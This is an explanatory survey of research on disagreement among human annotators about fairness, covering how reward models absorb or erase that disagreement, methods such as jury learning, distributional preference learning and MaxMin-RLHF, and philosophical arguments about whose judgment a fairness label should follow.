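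GPT-4o also answered controversial questions as a member of each group, and reward models scored the answers. Non-religious answers averaged −6.33, compared with −7.08 for Muslim answers and −7.23 for Buddhist ones. These differences may reflect a preference for some groups' views, GPT-4o's stereotypes of how Muslims or Buddhists write, or both.

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, used real answers to US opinion surveys instead. Seven reward models scored every possible answer to 493 questions. Elle turned the scores into percentages, as though each model were a population answering the survey, and compared them with the answers of 60 social groups. The same groups tended to be closest to all seven models, and the average correlation between the models' rankings of the groups was 0.67, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The closest match was with people from the American South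 who had less formal education.

A reward model can appear to match a group without having learned its members' opinions. If the model scores two answers equally, it gives each 50%, which is much closer to a group that splits 55 to 45 than to one that splits 80 to 20. Any reward model that barely distinguishes between answers would therefore seem to match divided groups better than groups whose members mostly agree. This could partly explain why groups with more extreme politics ranked low.

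Neither study shows that a lack of annotators from a group causes a reward model to match that group's judgments poorly. Li and colleagues suggest uneven recruitment as an explanation, but they note that developers often don't document who provided the feedback. To test this explanation, researchers would have to vary the annotators while keeping the replies and the underlying model the same.

### How reward models treat the people mentioned

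A reward model can also be unfair to the people mentioned in a prompt, regardless of who supplied the judgments. In Elle's tests, some reward models consistently scored sentences containing a stereotype higher than sentences contradicting it, while others showed almost no preference. Elle gathered most of the data in 2024, so newer reward models may behave differently.

*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested equal treatment more directly, using pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a person was Black or White, or female or male. Skywork, a recent public reward model, gave identical replies higher scores when the prompt mentioned a White person or a man.

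This bonus does no harm in training if every reply to the same prompt receives it. Demir and colleagues used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several replies to a prompt and learns to favour those with above-average scores. Adding a point to every reply also raises the average by a point, so the model still learns to favour the same replies. Training can cause harm if the reward model ranks replies differently depending on who is mentioned. For example, if it gives higher scores to a warm tone for women and to a direct list of steps for men, the chatbot will learn to answer women and men differently.

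The researchers found a similar pattern after training. They first fine-tuned a small model on 10,000 conversations that did not mention people, and its answers to the two versions of a prompt received similar scores. Reinforcement learning with Skywork then made the answers more helpful by the reward model's standard, but it also widened the differences between groups in yes-or-no decisions. Three AI judges found the answers less consistent in their advice, their tone and the abilities they assumed people had. Demir and colleagues designed training methods to prevent this, but the methods only slowed the growth of the differences.

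Human annotators could have contributed to Skywork's bias without noticing if they saw only one version of each prompt. But the bias could also come from the text used to pretrain the underlying language model. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these sources.

### What this leaves unknown about frontier models

All of these studies used small or publicly available models. Two of the seven models that Ali and colleagues trained did no better than guessing on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the largest reward model in the PRISM comparison had 27 billion parameters. The leading companies keep their preference data private, and human judgments are only one of their sources of feedback. A change of annotators might therefore affect their chatbots less than it affected these models, or more if reinforcement learning amplifies small differences in reward scores.

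Outsiders can test whether a company's chatbot treats women and men differently, but they can't tell from its answers whether a difference came from the annotators. The company could find out by having two groups judge the fairness of the same replies, training a copy of its model on each group's judgments, and asking both groups to evaluate both copies. It could publish the results without releasing any individual's judgments.

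## Ways to keep the variation in training

To keep annotators' differences available for training, developers usually need to store each answer separately, with some record of who gave it and what they were judging. Several training methods use such records, and others try to recover the differences without them. Most tests of these methods measure toxicity, helpfulness or general preference, so conclusions about fairness judgments are largely inference.

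### Recording who judged

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) describes how 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers filled in a survey about themselves, talked to chatbots and scored the replies. The dataset has 8,011 conversations and 68,371 scored replies, each linked to its annotator's pseudonymous profile. Researchers can compare the scores of, say, religious and non-religious people. But the annotators wrote their own messages, so PRISM rarely has two people's scores for the same reply.

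*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents a larger dataset, Community Alignment, in which people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India chose their favourite of four replies. In part of the dataset, at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, which fills this gap.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 1,500 | 3,603 |
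| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Conversations per annotator (median) | 6 | 26 |
| Written comments | On whole conversations | On 44% of comparisons |

Both datasets record what people like, not what they consider fair. The written comments in Community Alignment may capture a little of the information that reflexive annotation is meant to collect, at a lower cost.

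Varied annotators help little if the replies they compare are all alike. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith and others would want a secular one, but if the model writes four secular replies, no annotator can express a preference between the two kinds.

Researchers used everyday prompts to test how often 21 language models produced replies that expressed different values. When a model wrote four replies independently, the set included one that expressed traditional values only 15% of the time, and one that emphasised economic and physical security 30% of the time. When the researchers asked a model to write all four replies at once and make them "represent diverse values", the shares rose to 60% and 53%. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of reply makes another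 of the same kind less likely.

Zhang and colleagues also surveyed 15,000 people in the same five countries and report that the models' English replies fit the values of only 41% of respondents. The true share could be higher or lower, because each person's position on a dimension is an average of about seven choices, so even people with identical views would end up somewhat scattered.

The lack of variety also affected training. The researchers took PRISM's prompts and had GPT-4o pick whichever reply better expressed a given value, such as tradition. Models fine-tuned on ordinary replies hardly moved towards that value, and GPT-4o preferred their answers to the original model's only about half the time. With deliberately varied replies, the figure was roughly 70% to 90%. Replies from one model prompted for variety worked better than replies from 21 models without such a prompt.

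GPT-4o stood in for the annotators and also graded the results, so the experiment shows that a consistent preference is easier to learn from contrasting replies. It doesn't show how well models learn from people, who are less consistent. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that annotators who agree in ordinary preference data share the same views. Annotators with opposite views of hiring quotas have nothing to disagree about if two cautious replies say nearly the same thing.

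### A distribution of scores for each reply

Many existing datasets contain no information about annotators. Siththaranjan and colleagues, who proved the Borda count theorem, designed distributional preference learning for this situation. It uses the same comparisons as an ordinary reward model but learns a range of scores for each reply instead of one number. In the simpler of two versions, the range is a normal distribution with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ:

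P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) ÷ √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Φ turns the result into a probability, much as the logistic function does in the Bradley-Terry formula. Training adjusts the means and standard deviations until the formula fits the annotators' choices as well as possible.

Suppose replies A and B both have a mean score of 1, but nearly everyone finds A acceptable while people are sharply divided over B. The table shows how A and B would each do against a weak reply (mean 0, standard deviation 0.5) and a strong one (mean 2, standard deviation 0.5).

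| | Mean | Standard deviation | Beats the weak reply | Beats the strong reply | Lowest 1% of scores fall below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 92% | 8% | −0.16 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 69% | 31% | −3.65 |

An ordinary reward model can't reproduce this pattern, because B would need a lower score than A to explain its worse results against the weak reply and a higher score to explain its better results against the strong one. The new method can fit both results by giving B a wider spread of scores.

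The method also yields a measure of how much unrecorded context affects a whole dataset:

r² = variance of the mean scores ÷ (variance of the mean scores + average variance within replies)

For the four replies in the example, r² is 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 1.19), or about 0.30, so about 30% of the variation in scores comes from differences between replies, and the rest comes from influences missing from the data.

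Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on the Anthropic dataset, which mixes judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness. The normal-distribution version gave an r² of 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and, as expected, a lower value of 0.53 for the mixture. A second version, which assigns probabilities to a fixed set of scores and can therefore represent two opposed camps, gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Since 0.53 was the result for the mixture in one version and for the harmlessness data alone in the other, a developer can't conclude much from one r² value without something to compare it with.

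Learning the spread did not by itself make the reward model safer. The two versions scored the harmful reply to a jailbreak prompt higher in 30.5% and 32.1% of pairs, compared with 25.1% for an ordinary reward model trained on the same mixture. When the researchers ranked replies by the bottom 1% of their score range, the rates fell to 20.3% and 13.4% (last column of the table). Accuracy on helpfulness was about 66%, down from 68% for the ordinary model.

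When people judge replies for fairness, ranking the replies by their lowest scores would penalise any that some people strongly dislike. That could stop the chatbot from repeating a stereotype most users don't mind, but also from saying plainly that a policy is discriminatory. The spread of scores doesn't show who objects or why, and careless clicking can also widen it.

The method also cannot choose between replies that suit different situations. In the earlier career-break example, one reply suits a job applicant and the other suits an employer. Both would get the same mean and the same wide spread, so the reward model would mark both as contested and rank neither above the other.

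### Giving the reward model the context

*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) proposes specifying the context first and then judging the replies within it. The reward model receives a prompt, a reply and a description of the context, such as who is asking or which quality matters most, and scores the reply for that context.

They show that the error in the gap between two replies' scores has an upper limit with two parts:

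total error ≤ error within the true context + difference between the predicted gaps in the true and the guessed context

In the career-break example, the true gap was 1.39 in favour of A for an applicant and 1.39 in favour of B for an employer. Suppose the reward model predicts a gap of 1.2 in the right direction for whichever user it assumes. When the user is an applicant, its error is 0.19 if it assumes an applicant and 1.39 + 1.2 = 2.59 if it assumes an employer. A model that ignored the context and scored the replies equally would be off by 1.39, so assuming the wrong user can produce a larger error than ignoring the context.

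To train and test such models, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write over 20,000 examples, in pairs where changing the context reverses the preference. In one pair, a student wants an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. An essay about nutrition and history is better for a nutrition class, and one about the food industry is better for a business competition. When the researchers checked 100 examples of each kind of context, people agreed with the labels at least 95% of the time.

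A small reward model picked the right reply for 51% of these examples without the context, 87% with a short statement of what mattered, and 75% with a description of the scenario. Fine-tuning on similar examples raised the last two figures to 98.5% and 96%.

The gains on real people's choices were much smaller. For 1,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on chatbot replies, GPT-4 inferred a context from the prompt and the two replies. Adding this context raised the fine-tuned model's accuracy from 77.2% to 78.1%. Accuracy rose to 90.9% when GPT-4 was also given the person's choice, but then the context could reveal the answer. The method seems to work when somebody supplies the right context, but finding that context is the hard part.

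A single profile of a user might cover many prompts. Pitis and colleagues invented five users, had GPT-4 Turbo choose replies for them, and inferred each user's profile from 32 of those choices. Their fine-tuned model predicted 76% of the other choices with the inferred profile, compared with 53% without a profile and 80% with the true one. Real people's choices are probably less consistent than those of the invented users.

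Reward models can also ignore the context they receive. When the researchers added an instruction to prefer bad replies, the small reward model still agreed with the original human choice in 65% of the Chatbot Arena comparisons. Fine-tuning lowered this to 52%, and the figure for GPT-4 Turbo was 39%. A model that fully followed the instruction would have agreed far less often. A developer who adds "the user is an employer" to a prompt therefore needs to check that the scores change.

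### Modelling annotators and choosing a jury

When the missing context is who gave the judgment, a developer can model each annotator separately and decide later whose judgments to use. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) did this for toxicity, using 107,620 social media comments with five judgments each from a pool of 17,280 people. The model combines a comment's text with what it has learned about an annotator and their demographic groups to predict the score that annotator would give, from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic).

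The developer then specifies a jury, for example six men and six women. The system draws 12 matching annotators from the dataset, predicts their scores and averages them. It repeats this with many other juries of the same make-up and returns the median result, so a few badly predicted jurors have little influence.

Suppose the model predicts an average score of 0.8 from men and 1.4 from women for some comment, and the website removes anything that scores 1 or more. A jury of six men and six women would average 1.1, so the website would remove the comment, but it would keep the comment if the jury had nine men and three women, who would average 0.95. The software can find the smallest change in the jury that would reverse a verdict, and it can vary the jury with the topic, for example by reserving seats for women when an article concerns women. The equal-weight ensemble of classifiers built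 from the fairness survey applies the same idea with a fixed mix of votes.

Predictions for individual jurors were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard classifier that predicts the same score for every juror. Some of this improvement probably comes from learning who is strict and who is lenient. Gordon and colleagues cite earlier work on the same data in which a simple adjustment for each annotator's strictness made individual predictions far more accurate. Most annotators judged only about 20 comments, too few to show much about their views on particular topics.

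Gordon and colleagues also asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries. The share of non-White people on these juries was 2.9 times that in the dataset, and the share of non-binary people was 31.5 times. These juries changed 14% of the verdicts, so the choice of jury matters fairly often, but the experiment doesn't show that the communities would have preferred the new verdicts. The jurors' votes are also a model's predictions, so if the model is generally wrong about non-binary annotators, adding more of them to the jury repeats the error.

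Newer research supports modelling individuals as well as groups. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) cites two 2025 studies, by Orlikowski and colleagues and by Sorensen and colleagues, in which people's past answers or stated values predicted their judgments better than demographics did. These results fit the finding that gender and race only weakly predict an individual's fairness judgment. A jury chosen by demographics alone may therefore leave out differences that matter more.

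### Protecting the group that does worst

A jury still averages its members' scores. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) instead proposes fitting a separate reward function for each group, then training the model to make the lowest average reward among the groups as high as possible.

In an earlier example, 60% of annotators scored reply A at 100 and reply B at 30, while the other 40% scored A at 0 and B at 30. A has the higher average, but the max-min rule picks B because B's lowest group score is 30 and A's is 0. The rule would still pick B if the second group made up only 1% of annotators, so it protects small groups but also lets a very small group outweigh everyone else.

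The rule compares scores between groups, but pairwise choices don't put those scores on a common scale. A group's choices show only the differences between its own scores. Adding 50 to each of the second group's scores would leave its predicted choices unchanged, but its score for A would rise to 50. The lowest group score would then be 50 for A and 30 for B, so the rule would select A instead of B. Before applying the rule, a developer has to decide what counts as zero for each group, which is close to deciding how badly off each group is.

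The small test in *MaxMin-RLHF* used one preference for positive sentences and another for short ones, and the trained model learned to write sentences that were both. But groups that disagree about fairness often can't all get what they want, because one reply can't include and omit the same claim. The 2026 method by Brodkey and colleagues handles part of the scale problem by comparing what each group gets with the best result a single policy could give that group.

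### Simulated annotators

Recruiting enough people from every group is expensive, so some developers ask a language model to answer as a member of the group. Occhipinti and colleagues tested this in September 2026 with 23 openly available models of up to 70 billion parameters. The models judged how offensive, polite or intimate a text was on a five-point scale, with or without an instruction to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a Black woman. The researchers compared the spread of each model's answers with the spread in 43,402 judgments from 971 human annotators.

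They compared whole distributions because averages can hide differences. In one of their examples, two of four men gave a comment the second-lowest offensiveness rating and the other two gave the middle one. Of four women, two gave the lowest rating, one the middle and one the highest. The two groups have the same average. The similarity score is 1 when two distributions match perfectly, and it falls the further answers would have to move along the scale to make them equal. Between these women and men, it is only 0.75.

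When the models were not told to answer as a member of a demographic group, their answers were closest to those of White and college-educated annotators. Adding that instruction had little effect on average in the versions trained to follow instructions, because the match improved slightly for White people and men but worsened for Black people, Asian people and women. On offensiveness, telling the model to answer as a Black annotator lowered the similarity to real Black annotators by 0.074, which is like moving about 30% of the answers one step further away. For Black women, the similarity fell by 0.087. In the versions without instruction training, the match improved for every group.

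The next table shows how far each group's average offensiveness rating was from the overall average, and how far the instruction moved the models' ratings. Both are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Group | Real difference | Change produced by the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |

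*Changes are for the instruction-trained versions. (Occhipinti and colleagues)*

Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that the instruction triggers a stereotype of the group. The result for women supports this, since women rated almost exactly like everyone else but the models predicted they would be more easily offended. The evidence is weaker for Black annotators, because the models moved in the right direction and overshot by only 0.028. The loss of similarity probably has more to do with where the models' ratings started, because raising ratings that are already too high makes the match worse. On politeness, where the ratings started too low, raising them mostly improved the match, even when the change had little to do with the group's real views.

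The small AI judge that Rastogi and colleagues tried on harmful images did no better on average when the prompt included example ratings as well as the group to represent. The researchers also compared two automatic safety classifiers with their diverse annotators on these images. Both classifiers often missed images that the annotators found harmful, especially in the bias category. People trained in safety policy often missed them too, so the gap isn't purely a weakness of AI. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the misses because it used the higher of each annotator's two scores, one for harm to themselves and one for harm to others.

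A developer might settle for a model that predicts how divided people will be. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) asked models what share of annotators would call a post hateful, see a certain emotion in it, or prefer one chatbot reply over another. They compared ordinary chat models with versions trained to reason through problems that have a single checkable answer, such as mathematics. On contested items, the reasoning versions did better in only 18% of comparisons. Ni and colleagues read 40 examples and found that in 85% of them, the reasoning versions focused on the annotation guidelines as if everyone would apply them the same way.

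None of the models did well on the contested items. These were items on which the less common answer made up between a third and a half of responses, so always guessing an even split would have missed by at most 17 percentage points. The language models missed by 19 to 29 points on average, depending on the dataset and the settings. They weren't told that the items were contested, but the purpose was to test whether they could recognise such items. A small model fine-tuned on thousands of human answers beat the best language model on four of the five datasets. The exception was hate speech, the closest of the five to fairness judgments.

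AI annotations can still save money if people check some of them. Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, estimate each group's average rating by correcting the AI's answers with a small human sample. In simplified form:

group estimate = AI average on all texts + average of (human rating − AI rating) on the sampled texts

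If the AI's average rating for older annotators is 2.2, and its ratings on the sampled texts are 0.6 higher than those of real older annotators, the method subtracts 0.6 to get an estimate of 1.6. It also identifies the groups whose ratings the AI predicts worst, collects more human judgments from them and adjusts the weights to correct for the uneven sampling.

For offensiveness, the researchers estimated a range of plausible values for each group's average and aimed for 90% of the ranges to contain the true average. Ranges based only on GPT-5.2 playing a demographic role did so 13% of the time, compared with 95% after correction with human judgments. Most of the improvement came from the correction itself. Collecting more judgments from people aged 50 or over, the group hardest to estimate, reduced the error for that group from 5.6 to 5.2 percentage points compared with random sampling,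 but raised the average error across age groups from 3.9 to 6.0. The method estimates group averages, so it can reveal that a dataset misrepresents older people, but it doesn't supply a corrected label for each reply.

### Whether a model's own judgments stay the same

A developer who uses an AI judge also needs to know whether its judgments change with the task. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models make over 1.2 million choices between pairs of options. The models made some choices with no stated task and others while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. In one experiment, they chose which of two countries had, for example, the more interesting culture or the higher life expectancy.

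The models' choices differed significantly between tasks in 37% of 300 comparisons, when chance would produce about 5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive of the five models to the task. All five favoured countries in the Global South more than usual in video scripts, and countries in the Global North more than usual when given no task. In another experiment, the models' broad priorities stayed much the same, but the rates at which they traded one outcome for another, such as lives in different regions, typically changed by a factor of about 2.5.

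Judgments about fair shares were steadier in some ways. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) asked models to imagine being one of four pirates dividing a treasure, and compared their answers with those of 150 people who had seen the same cases. In one case, the pirate values their own items at $73 and the whole treasure at $236. The share is proportional because it is more than a quarter of the total, but the pirate might still envy someone else's.

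Changing the pirates to siblings or refugees, or giving the model a generous or selfish character, had few consistent effects. It mattered more whether the question was about accepting a share or swapping it. People judged 73% of shares acceptable when asked directly, but kept only 31% when offered a swap. DeepSeek-R1 showed the opposite pattern, judging 25% acceptable but keeping 46%. GPT-5.6-Terra hardly changed, at 30% and 26%. Part of the human difference arises because someone can think a share is fair and still want a better one. A developer who treats a preference for swapping as a judgment of unfairness would misread both people and models.

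The two studies don't really conflict, because Trhlik and colleagues changed what the model was writing and for whom, while Han and colleagues changed the characters but kept the decision the same. A model's answers can also be consistent without representing people's judgments. Most of the models in the pirate study accepted only shares that gave them no reason to envy anyone, while people accepted looser standards and disagreed about them. After fine-tuning on the human answers, one model mostly learned to give the most common answer, and another became much less accurate on the swap questions. Han and colleagues attribute this to the small amount of human data.

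### The cost of many judgments

Real judgments from many groups are affordable for a test set but not for a whole training set. Rastogi and colleagues paid each annotator $22.50 for about 50 images, or roughly 45 cents per judgment. At about 32 judgments per image, that is around $14 an image, or $14,000 for all 1,000 images, before website fees and discarded work. Zhang and colleagues paid $28 to $90 an hour, depending on the annotator's country and education.

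Even 32 judgments are too few to show much about group differences on a single item. To measure the gap between women and men on one yes-or-no question to within ten percentage points, a developer needs about 190 people of each gender. At 45 cents per judgment, that is about $170 per reply, or $1.7 million for 10,000 replies, and checking for unreliable answers costs extra.

A cheaper plan is to collect five judgments on every reply and more where the first five disagree. But if a group makes up 15% of annotators, 44% of randomly chosen panels of five will include none of its members. The plan would miss many replies that only that group objects to, unless the developer reserves places on the panels for its members.

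Jury learning can work with five judgments per comment because it learns about each annotator and each group from many comments. But most of the votes on any comment are predictions, so the developer still needs some items judged by many people to check the predictions.

### One reply to each user

Even if a developer uses all of these methods, the chatbot still has to send one reply. Suppose a user asks whether to leave a career break off a CV. The dataset records which annotators preferred which reply, and the reward model predicts that people will disagree about both replies and how each will score with applicants and employers. Someone still has to choose which scenario to assume, which jury of annotators to use or which group's score to follow. If nobody does, the reply will depend on the proportions in the data.

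When people disagree about what is fair, asking the user is often the best response, and a reply can also describe both views. But some tasks require a choice. A draft CV either mentions a career break or doesn't, and a moderator has to either delete a comment or leave it up. Even a reply that describes a disagreement puts one view first and leaves others out.

Adapting to the user creates its own fairness problem. A chatbot could guess a user's gender and apply the judgments of annotators of that gender. Two people with the same work history could then receive different advice because of their gender, which many annotators would call unfair.

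## Whose judgment a fairness label should follow

If a chatbot shouldn't give two people different advice because of their gender, its developer needs one judgment of what is fair. More data about annotators' disagreements won't settle whose judgment to use. Philosophers and computer scientists have defended at least four answers. A developer could follow one standard set by law, policy or experts, give extra weight to the people affected, combine everyone's views by a fair procedure, or keep the disagreement visible instead of resolving it.

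The secretary job advertisement in the study by Arzberger and colleagues, which required "native English proficiency", is a useful test. Nobody has measured how native and non-native speakers judge it, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose 80 native and 20 non-native speakers read it, and 72 of the native speakers and 5 of the non-native speakers call it fair. The majority label is then "fair", with 77% of the answers, although 15 of the 20 non-native speakers find the advertisement exclusionary.

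### One standard for everyone

The argument for a fixed standard is that an employer's right to turn away a qualified person shouldn't depend on how many people object. Non-native speakers are a fifth of this panel, so they will lose any vote in which nearly everyone else disagrees with them. A rule that job advertisements may ask only for what the work requires would protect them whether or not the majority sympathised. The secretary has to prepare polished documents and presentations, which a bilingual person with perfect English can do. The employer could therefore ask for fluent English but not native English, whichever panel judged the case.

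Experts who apply a standard can reach different verdicts from ordinary annotators. Aroyo and colleagues compared expert labels with the crowd's majority labels for their 350 chatbot conversations. These labels measure overall safety, not fairness. The experts and the crowd disagreed on 34% of the conversations, with 30% labeled unsafe only by the experts and 4% only by the crowd.

This lopsided split suggests that the experts were stricter, but not that they were right. They were in-house staff who write the guidelines for annotators, so their labels partly reflect a company's rules. In some of the 105 conversations, a large minority of the crowd, perhaps 45%, may also have answered "unsafe". If so, a developer could reduce some of the disagreement without consulting an expert by treating a conversation as unsafe when at least a third of annotators do.

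Experts are sometimes more lenient than other annotators. In the image study by Rastogi and colleagues, people trained in safety policy often passed images that a diverse group of annotators found harmful. Those experts would have poorly protected a minority that relied on them.

A written standard also needs interpretation. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, cites findings that the principles conflict or favour neither reply in a substantial part of preference data. In the vacancy example, equal opportunity counts against the language requirement, but an employer's interest in clear communication might count for it. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) compares annotators to judges, who also have to turn abstract principles into decisions, and argues that current methods leave annotators too much discretion without scrutiny. The paper warns of "alignment-washing",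 in which a company could advertise its fairness principles while the annotators' own priorities decide the labels.

But while judges still have discretion, courts require them to give reasons and let people appeal. Similarly, the experts in the chatbot study recorded a reason for each label, which other people can check, and *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* proposes measures of how annotators rank principles in practice. Detailed guidelines also made annotators far more consistent in the hate speech experiment by Röttger and colleagues.

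A developer would also have to check what the model writes. Razeghi shows that tests on a fixed set of texts can miss failures that appear only in the responses a model generates in use. A model could correctly label this job advertisement as exclusionary and still include "native speaker" when someone asks it to write another.

These safeguards make a standard easier to criticise, but they don't give the people who wrote it any special insight. If native speakers wrote the policy, they may not have noticed that the word "native" excludes anyone, and annotators following it would then consistently make the same mistake.

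### More weight for the people affected

Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, give two reasons to listen to the group that a text may harm. Its members are the most affected, and they probably have the most relevant experience.

These reasons can favour different people. If experience is what matters, a native-speaking adviser who has helped hundreds of migrants find work may deserve more weight than a non-native speaker who has never applied for a job in English. If the consequences matter, non-native job seekers deserve extra weight even if they notice nothing that others missed. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk that draws on the philosopher John Broome, supports the second reason by arguing that fairness requires respecting claims in proportion to their strength. An applicant who could lose a job has a stronger claim than an annotator who will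 never apply.

Standpoint theory, a branch of feminist philosophy, develops the argument from experience. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, summarise it in three claims:

1. What people are in a position to know depends on their history and social situation.
2. A standpoint is a set of concepts and skills that people develop together by reflecting on a form of oppression and resisting it.
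3. The standpoints of marginalised groups can give the people who hold them better knowledge of certain subjects.

Their example is a Black woman in the United States who recognises that "Strong Black Woman", which sounds like praise, can be a harmful stereotype. Someone without that background might label the phrase a compliment and see no reason to reconsider.

For the vacancy, the extra weight would have to be large to change the label:

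| How the answers count | Weighted share calling the vacancy fair | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Every answer counts once | 77% | Fair |
| Native and non-native speakers have equal influence as groups | 57.5% | Fair |
| Each non-native speaker's answer counts ten times | 44% | Unfair |
| Only non-native speakers' answers count | 25% | Unfair |

The advertisement's label changes once each non-native speaker's answer counts more than 6.4 times as much as a native speaker's. A developer who balances the two groups would still label it fair. Someone who thinks the affected group should prevail has to defend a much stronger rule than equal representation.

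Fleisig and colleagues built a model that predicts which group a social media comment targets and how offensive that group's members would find it, on a scale from 0 to 4. Its error in predicting the members' average rating was 0.59 points, compared with 0.76 for a model that ignored differences between annotators. Each comment had only five annotators, so the group's average probably often came from just one or two people. The results show how well a model can predict the group's reaction, but not whether the majority was wrong, despite the paper's title.

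One difficulty is that groups are not uniform. A quarter of the non-native speakers in the example have no objection to the vacancy. Fazelpour and Fleisher warn against treating demographic membership as a standpoint, because under the second claim people have to achieve a standpoint, and outsiders can achieve it too. A developer who recruits more non-native speakers may therefore miss the insight while believing they have included it. Fazelpour and Fleisher recommend working with community leaders, experts and advocacy organisations. Developers would then be more likely to find people who have thought about language and hiring, although those people may hold firmer views than most non-native speakers.

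Someone also has to decide who is affected. Fleisig and colleagues labelled 100 comments by hand, and their model named exactly the right groups in 58% of them and at least some of the right groups in 81%. The affected groups would probably be harder to identify for the vacancy. Besides native English, it requires a recent graduate with a "youthful and energetic attitude" who will work long hours, and it especially encourages women because of their supposed skill at multitasking. Older people, parents, men and women could all object to some part of it. If the developer decides that women are the affected group, the language requirement may go unnoticed, and women may disagree about whether the encouragement is welcome or condescending.

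A partial solution is to judge the advertisement passage by passage, with a different affected group for each. Another is to treat a group's objection as grounds for review instead of a verdict. Fleisig and colleagues suggest that when the targeted group disagrees with the majority, a system could flag the text as possibly mislabelled and send it to human moderators. The objections of 15 non-native speakers would then prompt a reviewer to ask why the employer wants native English. This version is easier to defend because a mistaken objection leads only to a review and nobody has to assume that the group is always right, but the reviewer still needs some way to decide.

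### A fair way of combining views

Reviewers will disagree too, and no philosophical argument is likely to convince all of them. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) concludes that the main task is to find fair principles for AI that people can endorse on reflection despite their different moral beliefs, rather than to identify the true moral principles.

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) draws on social choice theory, the study of voting and other collective decisions, for this purpose. A procedure is appealing because people who lose can still have reason to accept the result. A native and a non-native speaker who will never agree about the vacancy might agree beforehand that everyone should have a say and that adding near-copies of one option shouldn't change the outcome. Researchers can then check whether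 a given voting rule meets those conditions. Halpern and colleagues describe work of this kind, which proves that standard training methods fail some of the conditions.

People can also use a fair procedure to choose principles instead of labels. *A Matter of Principle?* (Gabriel, 2025), a talk on an argument developed with Geoffrey Keeling, criticizes telling models to be helpful, honest and harmless, because the instruction gives too little guidance across different settings and ignores the need to justify a system's operation to the people it affects. Gabriel and Keeling propose that models should follow principles produced by fair processes. For example, job seekers and employers could agree on which language requirements are acceptable, and annotators would apply that agreement to this advertisement without anyone voting on it.

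Either version can count prejudiced answers. Some of the 72 native speakers may have called the vacancy fair because they dislike foreigners or want fewer competitors. A vote gives those answers the same weight as answers from people who thought the job required native English.

Measures of how well a model represents its annotators have the same weakness. Gowaikar, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *From Efficiency to Equity*, calculate an error rate E for each annotator u and then compare two summaries across all k annotators:

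average error = (E₁ + E₂ + … + E_k) ÷ k

worst error = the largest E_u

Suppose one model wrongly predicts 10% of each native speaker's judgments and 40% of each non-native speaker's. With 80 native and 20 non-native speakers, its average error is 16%. Another model gets 20% wrong for everyone. Its average error is higher, but its highest error rate for any person is 20% rather than 40%. That makes it better by a standard that Gowaikar and colleagues take from the philosopher John Rawls, who gave priority to the people who are worst off. They also use the Gini coefficient, an economic measure of inequality, which is 0.30 for the first model and 0 for the second.

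Tests of such measures used people's preferences about generated images, public spaces and jokes, not fairness judgments. By this standard, a model that predicts a bigot's answers badly is unfair to the bigot. The person whose answers the model predicts worst may also be someone who answers at random, whom no model could predict. A developer would therefore have to remove unreliable answers before trying to help whoever is represented worst.

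Defenders of fair procedures can limit what a procedure may decide. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, Gabriel argues that AI systems in certain settings must support citizens' rights and promote fair outcomes, with particular attention to the worst-off. If equal access to work is one of those rights, a majority could not approve a requirement that shuts out qualified people. But someone has to define the rights before anyone votes, so part of the decision again depends on a fixed standard.

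Another reply is to examine people's reasons as well as their answers. A rejected applicant could not be expected to accept "I would rather not compete with foreigners" as a justification. The applicant could be expected to accept "Colleagues need to understand the secretary's documents", but that reason supports requiring fluent English, not native English. This test would exclude some prejudice without excluding any person from the process. It doesn't work if annotators only click "fair" or "unfair", and people can hide a bad reason behind a good one.

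### Keeping the disagreement visible

Fazelpour and Fleisher object to procedures that merely combine isolated answers, even if the formula is fair. They use the term perspectival homogenization for any part of AI development that unjustifiably suppresses relevant disagreement. Examples include majority voting, recruiting too few people with a relevant perspective, and publishing only the final labels.

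Their main argument is that when well-informed people disagree with us, we have a reason to be less confident, even before we hear their arguments. A developer who sees only the label "fair" doesn't see that disagreement. The full record would show that 15 of the 23 objections to the vacancy came from a fifth of the panel, which is a good reason to re-examine the label.

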